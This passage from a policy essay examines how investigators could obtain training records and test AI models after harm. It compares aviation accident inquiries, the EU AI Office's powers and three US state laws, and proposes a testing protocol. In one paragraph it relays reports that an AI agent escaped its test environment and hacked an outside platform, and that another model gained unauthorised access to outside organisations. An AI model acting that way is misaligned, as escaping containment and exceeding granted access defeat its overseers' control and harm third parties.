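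The Board can't employ a specialist in every aircraft component, so it invites outside organisations to join investigations as "parties". These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Their engineers join working groups led by the Board's investigators, and each party can propose findings. Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives can't participate, and only the Board decides the probable cause.

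The investigation of USAir Flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, shows the value of this arrangement. Boeing suspected that a pilot had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, while the pilots' union suspected the rudder itself. In 1996, in a test supervised by the Board, investigators pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold rudder valve. A Boeing engineer noticed in the results that a jammed valve could move the rudder the wrong way. This observation was crucial, and it came from a company with a strong interest in blaming the pilots. The Board recommended changes that October, and its final report in March 1999 concluded that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command.

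US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. The Board's regulations apply this bar to its analysis and finding of probable cause, but let parties use the investigators' factual reports. English law is less restrictive. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a case about a fatal biplane crash, the Court of Appeal allowed the claimants to rely on the official accident report.

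The American rule is attractive for AI cases because engineers may speak more freely if nobody can use the investigators' conclusions in a lawsuit. But it could prevent the warfarin patient from using the best available opinion on causation, and she probably couldn't afford to commission one herself. If AI investigations followed this rule, the factual record should include every test result, and her expert should be able to repeat the tests.

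### Where the aviation model fits badly

When an AI assistant gives a dangerous answer, the evidence stays on the companies' servers, where they can alter or delete it. An investigator therefore needs a preservation order and a copy of the weights in secure storage before any cooperation begins. After a plane crash, by contrast, the Board takes control of the wreckage and reads the flight recorders in its own laboratory.

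Parties to an aviation investigation also check each other's claims. Boeing and the pilots' union, for example, both had technical staff and wanted different answers. The clinic and the health company may want to blame the base-model developer, but they probably know much less about its model than the developer does. If one company built everything, there may be no other party that knows enough to check its claims.

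The NTSB similarly depended on Tesla to decode the car's data after a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. When Tesla published details before investigators had checked them, the NTSB removed it as a party to the investigation, although Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The NTSB could still demand records. An AI investigator would need the same legal power, and enough staff to interpret the records if the developer stopped helping.

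The EU's arrangement also differs from aviation's because the same authority investigates developers and fines them. This gives developers' engineers a reason to be careful about what information they volunteer.

### What the EU AI Office can obtain

The AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, full enforcement begins a year later, according to PPC Land. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't resolve its concerns, it can request documents, obtain access to a model and require corrections. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,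 block market access*).

The most useful power for obtaining training records is in Article 91 of the Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). It lets the Office request the documentation that developers must keep and any additional information needed to assess their compliance. The Office could therefore ask for dataset lists and training logs, but only if they are relevant to a duty under the Act, not just to help the patient trace her answer.

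The Office can also test the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can do so when the information it received is insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Under the implementing regulation, the Office can get access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

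Training data isn't on this list, but the list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that the data is included. A developer could answer that the article concerns access to a model, not to what went into it. The Commission could more easily claim access to saved checkpoints, since each is a set of weights. Without the data, the Office could still run swap tests and compare checkpoints, but it couldn't calculate influence scores or retrain the model.

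National authorities have a clearer power over training data. Article 74 of the *EU AI Act* gives them access to the data used to develop high-risk systems where their work requires it, though most duties for those systems don't apply yet. If an authority investigating the clinic's assistant needs help with the base model, Article 88 lets it ask the Commission to use its powers.

The health company can complain directly to the European Commission about the base-model developer, through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The patient would probably have to go to a national authority, because the Office's public complaint tool covers systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's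 file is unlikely to help her damages claim, because anyone who receives documents through access to the file may use them only in the Commission's proceedings or related cases about the AI Act. A court could still order the developer to disclose its own copies.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, links requests to two summer incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and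 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office reportedly considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly about catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They cover "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

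$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

weights to reach the threshold, or about 1.1 trillion. Later fine-tuning by the developer also counts towards the total, but the patient's base model could easily fall below it. Even if it didn't, one dangerous answer about ibuprofen would probably not be a "critical safety incident". The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone.

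AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, in force since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. An investigator could use the report as a lead, but couldn't determine from it what caused the incident.

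The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A new state office can consider adopting rules that require more information after an incident, which might eventually include training records. The Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible.

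That argument could be hard to check in a supply chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the original bill, which said a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated company modified may describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but a small company that fine-tuned the model and could supply the missing information may have no duty to report.

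Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring independent audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this. Those could include training records if the developer has promised in its framework to control training in a particular way, but the auditor does not investigate what caused an injury. The state receives a redacted report, not the underlying records.

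| Power | What it provides | Does it give access to training records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information | Required documentation and further information | Yes, if needed to assess compliance |
| EU model evaluations | Weights, code and hosting machines | Not expressly |
| EU national authorities, for high-risk systems | Documentation and datasets | Yes, where needed for their work |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
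| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and faster incident reports | No, unless new rules add it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours and, from 2028, audits | For the auditor, if needed to check compliance |

A separate California law, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. It also applies to substantial modifications, so it could cover a fine-tuning company that the frontier laws don't cover. However, investigators would still need another way to get the data itself.

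Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits for violations, while California's has no comparable clause. The New York and Illinois laws leave duties under other laws intact, so an injured person can still sue for negligence.

### When companies investigate themselves

A company investigating its own failure has the best evidence and a strong reason to prefer some explanations over others. A faulty prompt that engineers have already removed is less damaging to the company than a flaw in the weights of every copy sold. The company also knows that claimants will read whatever it publishes. Its report may be accurate but leave out tests that supported a different explanation.

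Regulators should still use these reports. Statements that hurt the company, such as OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy, deserve more weight than statements that clear it. If a company blames a customer's prompt rather than its own model, an outsider should repeat the company's test.

Rules on the independence of outside experts vary in strength. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Illinois forbids a financial interest between the auditor and the developer and bans payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. If a regulator chose the expert and the developer paid, the expert would have less reason to please the company.

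Secure access on the developer's premises can protect the weights from theft, but restrictions on that access can limit its use as evidence. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could probably review a policy under those limits, but an expert who couldn't take away test results would struggle to defend a finding. The EU regulation instead lets the Commission restrict the developer, by making it switch off logging of the Commission's tests. This stops the developer from learning which questions to expect, but the Commission then needs to keep its own complete log so that the developer can challenge mistakes.

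For the warfarin case, an agreed protocol could work like this:

1. Before testing, the companies and a neutral expert agree on the question, the definition of a harmful reply, the number of runs and which results would count against each explanation.
2. The expert checks the weights against a hash in the deployment records. If there is no hash, the expert compares the model's replies with old logged conversations.
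3. The developer's engineers operate the machines, while the expert supplies questions they haven't seen.
4. The expert records every run, including failed ones, and takes away the results but not the weights or private data.
5. Each company comments on the draft, and the final report includes any disagreement that remains.

The protocol can't help if the developer has already deleted the relevant version. It also needs a deadline and an expert with the final say, or a company could delay the tests by arguing over every definition.

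### The cost of fuller records

Critics usually object that record-keeping requirements favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments. California's legislature likewise said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a strong objection to requiring companies to save every step of a large training run, and making training perfectly repeatable could add prohibitive costs.

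It is much weaker for a small fine-tuning run. The health company's 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each take up 20 megabytes, at about four bytes per token. Three saved copies of a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, take up 42 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Staff time would cost more than storage. A reasonable minimum to keep would be the dataset, the settings, the name of the parent model and the weights before and after fine-tuning. If the health company fine-tunes on the developer's machines, the developer should keep the weights for it.

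Companies also worry that investigators will leak trade secrets. On-site review reduces that risk, and the EU regulation allows access to unredacted files to be limited to named outside lawyers and experts. Redaction works less well when the company chooses what to hide, although New York and Illinois require developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. Access to model weights should be especially well controlled because a thief could copy the whole product, but that risk doesn't justify refusing investigators access.

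Personal data is the hardest part of the objection. Conversations about health can identify patients even without their names, and keeping them longer gives hackers more time to steal them. A sensible compromise would be for the company to encrypt the conversations, give an independent custodian one of the two keys needed to open them, and delete them once the deadline for claims has passed. Data protection law may require earlier deletion for some patients. In those cases, the company should record how many conversations it deleted and keep the old model weights if it lawfully can, so that an investigator can at least test the model's answers.
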